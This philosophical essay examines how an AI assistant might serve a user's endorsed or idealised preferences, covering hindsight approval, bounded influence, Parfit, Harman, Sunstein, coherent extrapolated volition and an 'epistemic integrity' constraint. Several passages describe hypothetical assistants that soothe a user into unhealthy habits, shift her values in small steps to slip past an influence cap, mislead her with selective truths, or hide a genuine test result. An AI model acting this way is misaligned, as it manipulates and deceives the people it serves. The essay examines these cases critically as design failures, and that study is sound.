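Kanwal and Tran use the final verdict as a constraint, which is less dangerous than maximising it. Once Alice's dissatisfaction is below 2, the constraint gives the assistant no reason to lower it further. But their assistant also maximises its estimate of her well-being. If that estimate relies on how satisfied she seems, the assistant may still favour soothing her, and the constraint would not prevent this.

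### Does bounded influence repair this?

Kanwal and Tran don't expect any constraint to work alone. Bounded influence limits how far the assistant can change the person who gives the verdict. Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 8 out of 10 and would stay there without the assistant, but soothing her would reduce it to 2. If the assistant can shift her concern by at most 1 point, it can't take it below 7, and at that level Alice would presumably still object to a year of eating badly.

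This prevents the soothing, but almost entirely because of the cap. With only the cap, the assistant still couldn't reduce Alice's concern to 2, whereas with only reflective endorsement it could. Reflective endorsement adds protection against harms that don't change people's preferences. For example, if the assistant talks Alice into an expensive gym contract that she never uses, she will regret the contract even though her values may not have changed. That protection seems worth having, though it doesn't help with manipulation.

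The cap also weakens the case for consulting hindsight. People trust their later judgement partly because they expect to have learned something and perhaps to care about better things. A tight cap keeps Alice's values much the same, so her later verdict reflects new experience but little growth in what she cares about. If the cap is loose, her values could have improved much more, but the assistant could also have produced them.

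An assistant can also get around the cap in at least two ways. First, if the designer starts a new period each year with Alice's current preferences as the baseline, the assistant can lower her concern for her health from 8 to 7, then to 6, and so on, with her approval each time. Second, the cap covers preferences but not beliefs, so an assistant could end Alice's worries by persuading her that burgers are good for her, while leaving her concern for her health at 8. Epistemic integrity is meant to prevent this second method.

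A designer might instead require approval from both the first Alice and the last. This would rule out the soothing, since the first Alice objects to it. But in the original case, where Alice changes her mind unaided, it would rule out both ordering the fast food and refusing to.

### The nobleman's promise

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who asks his wife in advance to ignore his later verdict. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with her consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted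 later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that her husband, now older, can't release her from a promise she made to his younger self. If she keeps it, he may resent it for the rest of his life, in which case keeping it would fail a test of endorsement in hindsight. Anyone who thinks she should keep the promise must hold that endorsement in hindsight isn't always decisive.

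But it is easy to side with the younger man in this case, because his plan would help a great many peasants and most readers prefer his early ideals to his later ones. Suppose instead that a young landowner expects to become more generous with age, and makes his wife promise to stop him from giving anything away. Few people would want her to keep that promise. So the original case doesn't show that earlier selves have authority over later ones just because they are earlier.

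It does show that someone can reasonably judge now which of her later verdicts to trust. Alice could tell her assistant to take her seriously if she changes her mind after talking to her doctor, but to discount any contentment the assistant itself has caused. That would be a preference-change preference, and it would address the assistant's soothing more precisely than a general rule favouring either the earlier or the later Alice.

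### When being glad is not a reason

Foreseen approval can be a poor guide to choice even without manipulation. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case where it seems to work. She will be glad tomorrow if she stays in to work on her paper instead of going to a film, so she should stay in. This reasoning fails if the later attitude is unreasonable, as when a drug would make her happy with terrible choices, or if it rests on misleading evidence. Harman sets such cases aside and asks whether reasonable, well-informed gladness is enough to justify a choice.

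Harman argues that expecting to be glad of a choice later isn't enough to show that one should make it. She considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a child. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad he existed, and her gladness would be reasonable. Harman thinks she should still wait. If she waits, she may have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that too. If being glad later were enough to show what she should do now, she should both conceive now and wait, which is impossible.

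One might say that this makes both choices fine. Harman disagrees, because the girl's life will go much better if she waits, and she is in a position to see that. (Harman's other main example, whether parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, is more controversial because it involves comparing deaf and hearing lives.)

Harman argues against the principle that, roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and you won't be in a worse position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because the aim of belief is always truth, and the truth about a given question doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom one loves. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child, and before conceiving she has no child to love. Expecting to be glad of a choice is therefore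 useful only when it is a sign that the choice is best by the standards that apply when making it.

This is a problem for Kanwal and Tran's formula, since the girl's dissatisfaction could be zero whether she conceives now or waits. It also suggests asking why Alice would be glad. If she would be glad of a refusal because she slept well and felt better, that is some evidence that refusing was right. But she might instead be glad to have spent every evening with an AI companion because by then she had grown attached to it. Her attachment might be reasonable, but it wouldn't be a reason to start spending her evenings that way.

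An AI that gradually changes Alice's values may be closer to another of Harman's examples. Someone who joins the Army Reserves in peacetime will become tougher and more respectful of authority, and will come to value these traits. Harman thinks this foreseen approval isn't a good reason to join either, though she admits the mistake is less obvious in this case.

A stricter test would require both that a person would be glad if she did something and that she would regret not doing it. None of Harman's cases refutes this principle, but she has doubts about it and leaves open whether it is true. Applied to an AI, the test would at least remove the excuse that Alice is glad after being soothed, since she might be equally glad not to have been soothed if she had become healthier instead.

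### Experiences that change the judge

Being glad of a choice later can't guide that choice unless someone can predict it. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they couldn't learn any other way, and also change what they care about. Having a first child may do both. A woman deciding whether to have one can't tell by imagining motherhood how much she would value it, and it is unclear whether her present or future preferences should decide. Paul suggests that she might choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

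Perhaps an AI could predict her verdict from what thousands of parents have said. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) defends a similar idea, that a woman can decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about the value of parenthood. It also considers the objection that such testimony is unreliable because parents will think of how glad they are that their own children exist. An AI that learned from satisfied parents, or from satisfied users of AI companions, would have the same problem.

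People may still have reason to consider their future selves. Parfit thought that reasons a person will have later can count now, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that they sometimes do. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should evaluate each option by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it.

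The result in the conspiracy example depends heavily on the weights. Suppose present Bob has weight *w*, his future selves share the remaining 1 − *w*, and his past selves have none. He starts in his natural state, with the same scores as before. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the average is −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*), or 100 − 200*w*. If it always leaves him alone, all his selves stay in the natural state and the average is 10. Converting him therefore gives the higher average whenever *w* is below 0.45.

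Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set of weights. This is a fairly small problem for someone making her own decision, because she can choose weights she finds acceptable. But a designer would have to choose them for other people, and the system's actions would help determine which future selves existed to be counted. The method also requires scores that are comparable between selves, as adding up Bob's ratings does.

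### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Policymakers had a version of this problem before AI designers did. A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. For example, a cafeteria might put the salads first. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein write that nudges should make people better off by their own judgment. This sounds modest because it seems to let the people being nudged set the standard.

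Robert Sugden objected in *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017) that people may not regard their lapses as errors. Someone who breaks her diet to eat a slice of cake may admit that she had planned not to, yet not think she made a mistake. If so, a planner who steers her away from the cake is treating one of her judgements as if it were her only one.

Sunstein's reply, *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018), separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and need help satisfying it, like a driver using GPS. In the second, people have a self-control problem and agree that they have one. In the third, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what they want afterwards. Sunstein accepts that his standard doesn't give a single answer in the third kind of case.

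In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the participants who kept their time limits fit Sunstein's claim that many people want help with self-control. Sugden's objection seems right about the many who didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and an assistant could often identify such people by asking.

The third kind of case is harder because asking the person doesn't settle it. *"As Judged by Themselves"* (Paul and Sunstein, 2019) discusses choices that change the person who judges them. If Alice would approve of either result once she had it, a planner can't use her approval to decide which way to nudge her. For such cases, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people actively choose. The first option requires a view of what is good for people, and the second replaces Alice's own verdict with the choices of better-informed people.

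This kind of case is probably more common with AI assistants than with cafeterias. An assistant that talks to Alice every day can learn what changes her mind, while a shelf of salads is the same for everyone and affects one lunch.

### Asking users what they endorse

Some researchers have begun to build endorsement into AI systems. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name for YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. The extension tries to serve users' "reflective preferences", which emerge as people consider their goals, their values and how they want the feed to shape their time. A user might ask to see more scientific fun facts and to avoid video games. Compass suggests such preferences while she watches and asks her whether particular videos fit them. If fewer than 6 percent of her recent videos match something she asked to see, it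 searches for matching videos and plays them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. It can also insert videos into the feed and remove unwanted ones.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to leave the feed to write preferences or adjust the recommendations. Each person did up to five half-hour sessions.

| Average per participant | Compass | Manual version |
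|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what they asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Background runs to steer the algorithm | 21.5 | 5.9 |

People seem to revise what they ask for much more often if the opportunity appears in front of them. The better match is less surprising, because Compass steered the algorithm far more often and inserted 107 videos directly. The match shows that the tool can deliver what people ask for, but not that they were better off for having reflected. Compass users also rated their time as better spent, which is closer to endorsement in hindsight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study had only 15 participants, recruited through personal connections at a university, so it could have missed a real effect.

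Most of the preferences people wrote were about topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. Few were about compulsive use or how varied the feed was. Barua and colleagues think this is partly because prompts inside a feed direct attention to whatever is on the screen. Participants also added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, where Compass makes suggestions. The system therefore helped form some of the preferences it then served. But a user who accepts a suggestion to see fewer video games is at least making a choice she can see and reverse.

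Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked about regret directly, in a much larger study. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot either knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier conversations, or had a summary of a long survey they had filled in. At the end, participants said whether they regretted sharing information about themselves, whether it had been the right decision, and whether they would do it again.

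Regret was slightly higher with both personalised chatbots, by 0.08 standard deviations with memory and 0.13 with the survey, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of about 0.3, so a small increase remains possible. The questions covered only regret about what people had disclosed, not whether they were glad of the advice or the five days as a whole.

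Another result makes the answers about regret harder to interpret. After the study, participants found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI than they had before, by an average of 0.74 points. Everyone had used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the conversations caused this shift. But by the time participants judged their own disclosures, they had on average become more lenient about such disclosures, a mild version of what happened to Alice.

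Participants may also not have known exactly what they were approving. Over the five days, the number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although the two groups described their conversations as equally deep and intimate.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users should be able to easily find and delete anything they have shared but can't reflectively endorse. That would help someone who comes to regret a disclosure, but not someone who no longer minds a disclosure she would have regretted by the standards she held on the first day. To detect this change, researchers would have to ask people beforehand which disclosures they would regret, then compare those answers with what they say at the end.

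## What a person would endorse under ideal conditions

Alice's approval today may rest on ignorance, and her approval in a year may result from her assistant's influence. Many philosophers have therefore turned to what she would want if she knew the facts, had time to think and was free from manipulation. Idealisation means replacing a person's actual preferences with these hypothetical ones.

Everyday cases make the idea attractive. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, mentions a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it contains poison, and someone who no longer wants to see a man hanged after learning that the man is the defence attorney. In both cases, the information seems to improve the person's desires. If Alice's assistant has soothed her with half-truths about her blood pressure, a fully informed Alice would presumably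 recognise them as misleading, so her contentment would no longer excuse the assistant. The standard also still seems to be her own, since it consists of desires she would have.

### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when it could affect the desire, without anyone praising, rewarding or pressing her. Brandt counts only information that the science and public evidence of her day could supply. If a man avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child, dwelling on how most dogs behave might extinguish the aversion, and it would then count as irrational.

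Allan Gibbard objected that imagining something vividly can distort desires as well as correct them. Someone who pictured her companions' digestion in detail might no longer want to dine with them, but this hardly shows that wanting their company was a mistake.

In two 1986 papers, Peter Railton treats the informed person as an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and craves milk, which he finds comforting. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

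The advisor is useful because the ideal self's own desires may not suit the actual person. Michael Smith illustrates this with Watson's furious squash player. An ideally calm player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player might hit the winner if he got that close, so his calm self would advise him to leave the court.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict or are too hard to predict. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves what he wants better than giving him box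 A.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies the proposal to one person at a time. It distinguishes theories like Railton's, which define a person's good, from coherent extrapolated volition, which estimates what is good. An estimate can be useful even if it is vague or sometimes wrong. Still, several objections to theories like Railton's also apply to coherent extrapolated volition, because the AI would need to know which hypothetical person to estimate.

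### Can one mind compare every life?

To advise Alice on how to live, her ideal self would have to know what each of her possible lives would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubts that any single person could take in all the points of view Alice would have in those lives. What someone notices and appreciates in a life depends on her character, and different lives would give Alice different characters. If she could appreciate a monk's life the way a monk does, she might not be able to appreciate a stockbroker's life the way a stockbroker does.

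Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how the ideal self could learn about each possible life. Reports of a life would leave out what it is like to live it. Living the lives one after another fails because earlier experiences change later ones. Someone who remembers many first kisses, for example, could not experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Some lives also depend on ignorance, such as that of an Amish woman who knows little of the world outside her community. The ideal self could lose its memory before each life and recover all the memories at the end. But it would then remember many verdicts by people with different values, and it would still need a standpoint from which to weigh them.

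*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests that an AI could simulate several versions of Alice, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No single mind would then have to live every life. However, the designer would have to decide which versions to include and how they vote, and simple majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did with Alice's three rankings of meals.

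The objection is probably not fatal for most of what an assistant does. Lonnie's advisor needs to know about dehydration, but doesn't need to know what Lonnie's life as a monk would be like. The objection is much more serious for choices that would change the person judging them, such as whether to have a child, and those are also the choices where people would most like an ideal self's advice.

### Advice from a stranger

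Even if a fully informed Alice is possible, the actual Alice may not care what her informed self thinks. Rosati argues that such a self's judgements can lack authority for the actual person. One reason is that the theory starts from the person's current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. Alice may want to become someone who doesn't care about burgers, and an ideal self built from her present tastes could ignore that ambition. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations, so idealisation should start from them too. This seems right, and Yudkowsky explicitly includes such ideals when he refers to the people we wish we were.

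The ideal self is still strange, though. Sobel argued, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations idealisation removes help shape how people value things. A person with a few decades to live and a poor memory has reasons to treasure an old friend, but those reasons might mean little to a being with neither limitation. Sobel also worried that the informed self might see the actual person's life much as people see life after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

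Railton can partly answer the last worry, because the advisor in his theory considers what to want assuming he will be in the actual person's position. An advisor who accurately understood Alice's life would also know that she enjoys it. But he might still dread losing his powers, and a theorist who rules out that dread because it leads to the wrong advice is no longer relying on the advisor's judgment to determine what is good.

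In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) suggests that a being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself, which shows him its favourite world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something he can't understand. The short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The galaxy-sized Carlsmith insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether it would let him see something precious or turn him into an alien.

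*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces theories that base a person's good on her desires to the intuition that the standard for her life should not be completely alien to her own ends. This becomes harder to guarantee as idealisation goes further.

### Why correct people's attitudes at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions why a theory of value should appeal to idealised desires. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's battery, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time simply were whatever her watch displayed, she would have no such reason. Enoch thinks that theories like Railton's face the same problem. They hold that something is good for Alice because she would want it if she were informed, and deny that her wanting it merely detects a value that was already there.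 They therefore need another reason to prefer her informed desires to the ones she has.

One defence of idealisation is that it gives more plausible results. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument, but thinks a theory needs some rationale beyond matching the answers people already believe. He adds that a person's good was based on her attitudes in order to connect it to her, and her actual attitudes seem to do this better than hypothetical ones.

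The best reply comes from Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a researcher might have the taster clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. The researcher doesn't need to know the answer in advance, or think that one flavour is objectively best. These steps ensure the taster responds to what each flavour is like. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. On this view, information gives Alice's desires the right object without replacing them with somebody else's.

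Sobel's reply explains why a theory might correct Lonnie's craving, but it has two limits. First, it relies on an accurate forecast of each option, "emotional as well as intellectual" in Henry Sidgwick's phrase, and Sobel's earlier paper argued that nobody could have such a forecast for whole lives. He acknowledges this difficulty and leaves it open. Second, the reply justifies correcting a lack of information, but little else. An angry man may know exactly what revenge would be like and still want it. In that case, the reply gives no reason to favor what he would want after calming down.

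Enoch was not persuaded either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already conceded that his challenge has much less force against theories that openly revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that Brandt and Railton both offered their theories as revisions of this kind. The challenge also doesn't affect a designer who thinks there are independent facts about what is good for Alice. The designer can improve Alice's judgement to make it a more reliable guide to those facts, just as she would charge a watch so that it tells the right time. But she would then have to accept that even ideal Alice could be wrong.

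### Too many ideal selves

Idealisers usually want the ideal self to be calm, imaginative, unbiased and consistent, as well as free of factual errors. There are many ways to produce such a person, and Carlsmith asks what could make one of them the right one. Suppose that a novel containing no falsehoods or bad arguments regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She now sees the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had helped her understand things better.

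One option is to choose the procedure without consulting her attitudes. Full information is the most natural candidate, but it doesn't determine how to settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. The order in which she learns things might also affect what she ends up endorsing, even if she eventually learns them all.

Another option is to use the procedure for reflection that the person actually favours. But she may favour several, or favour one that would lock in her current errors. Carlsmith also asks why her views about procedures should overrule everything else she cares about. If she learned that her preferred method of reflection would make her stop loving her children, she could reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

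The remaining option is to use the procedure a person would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular, because idealising her already requires a procedure. Requiring that the person a procedure produces approve of it doesn't help much, because brainwashing can pass the same test. A cult convert may sincerely regard her conversion as the moment she began to see clearly. Adding further checks only postpones the problem. Even if ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would make a good panel, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might catch their mistakes.

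Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are best treated as candidate advisors, and that a person must decide for herself how far to trust each one. They can still be useful where they agree. He doubts that many plausible versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about much else. This is sensible advice for someone thinking about her own life, but an AI that predicts what Alice's ideal self would want must already have a procedure for idealizing her, and someone else will have chosen that procedure if Alice didn't.

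### The circularity argument

Franklin and colleagues make a short argument about who does the choosing. With its unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Many fields hold that to truly serve a person's interests is to respect her idealised preferences.
2. These are the preferences she would have under certain conditions, typically full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time.
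3. Different conditions could give her different preferences.
4. The requirement to use these conditions and not others is itself a meta-preference.
5. So what counts as serving her interests depends on meta-preferences.

Franklin and colleagues infer that any account of a person's best interests must consider her meta-preferences, but they go no further. Taking the argument one step further raises a problem for justifying meta-preferences by idealisation. Suppose Alice wants reason to govern her appetites, and a designer defends this meta-preference by saying that she would endorse it after an hour of calm reflection. Calm reflection already favours reason over appetite. Alice might endorse something different while hungry and standing outside a burger bar, and the designer needs a reason to discount that answer that doesn't come from the same test.

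The fourth premise is the weakest. If a designer picks the ideal conditions, those conditions are a meta-level constraint that may not match any of Alice's meta-preferences. The argument then isn't circular, but the designer can no longer claim to be merely following her wishes. If the conditions come from Alice, they come from either her actual meta-preferences, which may be mistaken, or idealised ones, which require ideal conditions of their own. Sobel's reply to Enoch partly answers this problem, because there is a reason to correct someone's picture of an option even if she doesn't like being corrected. The reply offers no comparable reason to require calm or plenty of time.

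Idealisation is still useful despite this circularity. Alice can take her trust in calm reflection for granted while she examines her other meta-preferences, and later examine that trust by looking at what calm reflection has led her to do. This lets her find and fix conflicts among her views, but it can't justify any of them independently of the others.

### Someone who trusts strong emotion

The argument matters most for people who reject the usual conditions. Suppose Nadia decides, after weeks of careful thought, to take a job abroad. While saying goodbye to her sister at the airport, she is overwhelmed by the feeling that she should stay. She has always believed that moments like this show her what she really wants, and that a few quiet days let her talk herself out of it. An assistant that serves the preferences she would have when calm and unhurried will help her board the plane, overruling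 her own view of which of her states to trust.

A defender of calm could say that the ideal Nadia would know how the airport felt, since a full forecast includes emotions. That knowledge would correct the calm Nadia if she had failed to imagine missing her sister, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement if she remembers the feeling perfectly and gives it less weight. The defender also can't assume that emotion makes people erratic. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lee, Amir and Ariely as evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A consistent decision can still be wrong, but the finding removes one common reason for dismissing decisions like Nadia's.

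But letting each person's own view decide can go badly wrong. A man in a deep depression may be convinced that despair shows him the truth and that his cheerful plans were a way of hiding from it. His view has the same form as Nadia's, but hardly anyone would want an assistant to act on it. The difference seems to be that Nadia's feeling responds to something that matters, her sister, while his illness is distorting his view of everything. Defining ideal conditions as calm gets his case right but may get hers wrong, while letting each person's own standard define them has the opposite problem.

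### One small step instead of an ideal limit

Armstrong proposes a way to learn what people want without appealing to a distant ideal self. He starts from the observation that a person has few of her preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about her politics or her taste in music, but a question would bring them to mind at once. In Armstrong's model, she pictures the world in terms of a few properties and judges one set of possible states better than another. He writes this judgement as a number *J*(*s*, *s*′), whose sign shows which set she prefers and whose size shows how strongly. Swapping *s* and *s*′ therefore reverses the sign.

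A one-step hypothetical is a question about what judgement a person would make after one brief prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. The prompt must be the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts can't have influenced her. The AI estimates how she would react to each of many prompts separately, without actually sending any. Some could raise matters she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

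Armstrong asks what a person would think on meeting a new problem, without making her cleverer or better informed in general. He describes this as the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition. He discards reactions from unreasonable situations, because drugs or brain surgery could get people to endorse almost anything. If Alice says in an ordinary conversation that she wishes her preferences were more like those of her ideal self, that wish counts as one of her meta-preferences. Otherwise, what her ideal self would want doesn't count.

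One commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent an answer, which they later defend to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that he expects a bit of both. He thinks the later defence isn't a problem because nobody actually asks the questions, so nobody has an answer to defend. He also expects rewording these questions to produce contradictory answers more often than rewording familiar ones, and he considers the pattern of contradictions informative.

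Asking Alice a question only hypothetically keeps it from changing what she wants afterwards, but her hypothetical answer may still be a product of the question. Alice might say yes if a friend asked whether her assistant should protect her from junk food when she is upset, but no if the friend asked whether it should overrule her then. If she had no view before either question, there is no hidden preference for the AI to find, and its designer must decide how much each wording counts. Armstrong admits that his choices in combining such answers are somewhat arbitrary, and he aims for an adequate result because he doubts that an optimal one exists.

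Asking for only one step also leaves many errors in place. The woman whose family kept her from university might say she isn't interested when asked a single question about a scholarship. She might answer differently after a year among students, but Armstrong's method excludes that answer because the year would have exposed her to new influences.

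## Epistemic integrity

It is hard to define a fully informed Alice, and no one can consult her, but an AI can at least avoid leaving the actual Alice worse informed. Kanwal and Tran's fourth proposed constraint requires this, because preferences depend partly on beliefs. In earlier research, they found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

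At each step, for every belief *b* that influences what Alice wants, the constraint requires

E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ)

The E means the left side is an average over possible outcomes. "Error" is the distance between her belief and what "an appropriate evidential standard" supports. An AI may also help reduce errors where reliable evidence is available, but the formula doesn't require that.

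Read literally, the formula is very strict. An explanation that corrected nine of Alice's beliefs about nutrition but slightly muddled a tenth would violate it, as would a lesson that confused her at first and enlightened her a day later. Like the coherence formula, it also has no baseline, so the assistant violates it even if a friend convinces Alice that vitamin pills cancel out fast food. Kanwal and Tran say only that a system should not worsen errors, so they presumably mean to compare Alice's error with what it would have been without the assistant.

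The constraint concerns effects on beliefs, so it differs from a requirement of honesty. Suppose burgers raise Alice's risk of heart disease by 20 percent and she thinks they don't raise it at all. If the assistant claims 40 percent and she averages the two figures, she ends up with the right number because it lied to her. It could also tell her truthfully about a great-uncle who ate burgers every day and lived to 97, and leave her more mistaken without saying anything false.

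The constraint doesn't require full disclosure either. Alice wrongly believes that the local salad bar has closed, and an assistant that knows better can keep quiet, since silence leaves her error where it was. It also doesn't protect her freedom to reason for herself. If the assistant encourages her to read the medical studies and make up her own mind, she will probably get some things wrong that it could simply have told her. She might accept a few mistakes as the price of understanding the subject, but the formula counts only the mistakes. (It also misses manipulation that leaves her beliefs accurate.)

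### A genuine test result that misleads

Suppose Alice has inherited a condition that makes red meat bad for her, and she gives this a probability of 0.7. A common measure of error is the squared distance from the truth, which here is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. She takes a home test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition, and the result is negative. If she reasons correctly, her probability falls to 0.5 and her error rises to 0.25.

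Now suppose the result goes first to her assistant, who knows she has the condition. Passing it on would nearly triple her error, so the constraint requires the assistant to hide a real test result from her.

The assistant should tell Alice everything it knows when it can. But it may know only because her identical twin, who also uses it, told it in confidence about a much more reliable test. Then it can't give Alice the evidence that would outweigh the home test.

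Kanwal and Tran measure error against an evidential standard instead of the truth. Whether this solves the problem depends on whose evidence sets the standard.

| Whose evidence counts | Is passing on the negative result a breach? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | Yes | It may hide evidence against whatever it already believes |
| Alice's own | No, since her evidence now supports 0.5 | One-sided evidence also passes |
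| The public's | Unclear | Public evidence says little about Alice's body |

In practice, an assistant doesn't know the truth, and some of its beliefs are wrong. If it measured Alice's error against its own beliefs, it would treat good evidence against them as a source of error. Measuring her error against her own evidence avoids this, but the assistant could then show her only the studies that favour red meat. Her measured error would stay at zero as long as she believed what those studies supported.

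Public evidence works better for questions such as whether vaccines are safe. But experts can be wrong, and the people who correct them start out in the minority. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued, correctly, that bacteria caused many of them. An assistant that used the medical consensus of the time as its standard would have judged their evidence misleading.

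A more promising solution is to judge general rules of disclosure. Kanwal and Tran's constraints apply to policies, so the assistant could ask whether always passing on test results reduces error on average, before it looks at any particular result. The answer still depends on how error is measured. If Alice has the condition, the test has a 70 percent chance of coming back positive, and a positive result would raise her probability of having it to about 0.84. The table compares squared error with logarithmic error, which in this case is equivalent to one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest.

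| | Squared error | Logarithmic error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.090 | 0.51 |
| Positive result | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| Negative result | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| Average over the two results | 0.092 | 0.47 |

An assistant that knew Alice had the condition could suggest the test if error were measured logarithmically, but not if it were measured by squared error. More generally, if someone knows how reliable a test is and updates correctly, seeing the result never raises their expected logarithmic error, whatever the truth is. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic measure and apply it to rules. The rule would still mislead Alice in this instance, but an honest doctor who reports a false negative also misleads the patient.

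### Epistemic paternalism

Some philosophers would defend hiding the result. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, in order to make her beliefs more accurate. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the term in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), pointed out that courts do this routinely. Judges keep hearsay and a defendant's past crimes from juries partly because jurors might give this evidence too much weight. Goldman saw no general principle that entitles jurors to all the evidence if they reach more accurate verdicts with less.

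Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij goes further in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argues that others may impose help that would correct people's biases, because people overestimate their own reliability and so tend to refuse it. He sets two main conditions. The interference must be highly likely to improve some people's beliefs and make nobody's worse, and the epistemic reasons for it must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones.

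Hiding Alice's result plausibly meets the first condition, if the assistant really knows that she has the medical condition, but it looks much worse by the second. The test concerns her own body, she chose to take it, and she trusted the assistant to tell her the result. Jurors, by contrast, are deciding somebody else's fate and have no personal claim to hear about the defendant's past.

Courts also control evidence in a way that people can check. The rules are public, and lawyers for both sides see what the judge excludes and can appeal. Alice's assistant would act alone and in secret, and its rule would stop working if she found out about it. If she knew that it withheld negative results only from people who have the condition, she could infer from a missing result that she has it.

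These differences don't rule out all epistemic paternalism by AI. An assistant that puts well-supported studies above a stranger's blog post is deciding which evidence Alice sees first, and few people would object if she could still find the post. But the constraint seems to need a second rule against concealing relevant evidence that someone has asked for. Otherwise an assistant that is confident in its own views always has a reason to censor.

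### Why someone would want accurate beliefs

The simplest argument for epistemic integrity is that people rely on their beliefs to choose means to their ends. Alice wants to be healthy, and her preference for one meal over another depends partly on what she thinks each will do to her. If the assistant makes those beliefs less accurate, she will tend to choose meals that don't get her what she wants. This argument appeals only to preferences she already has.

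The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument a precise form in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides:

Σ P(*e*) · max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*)

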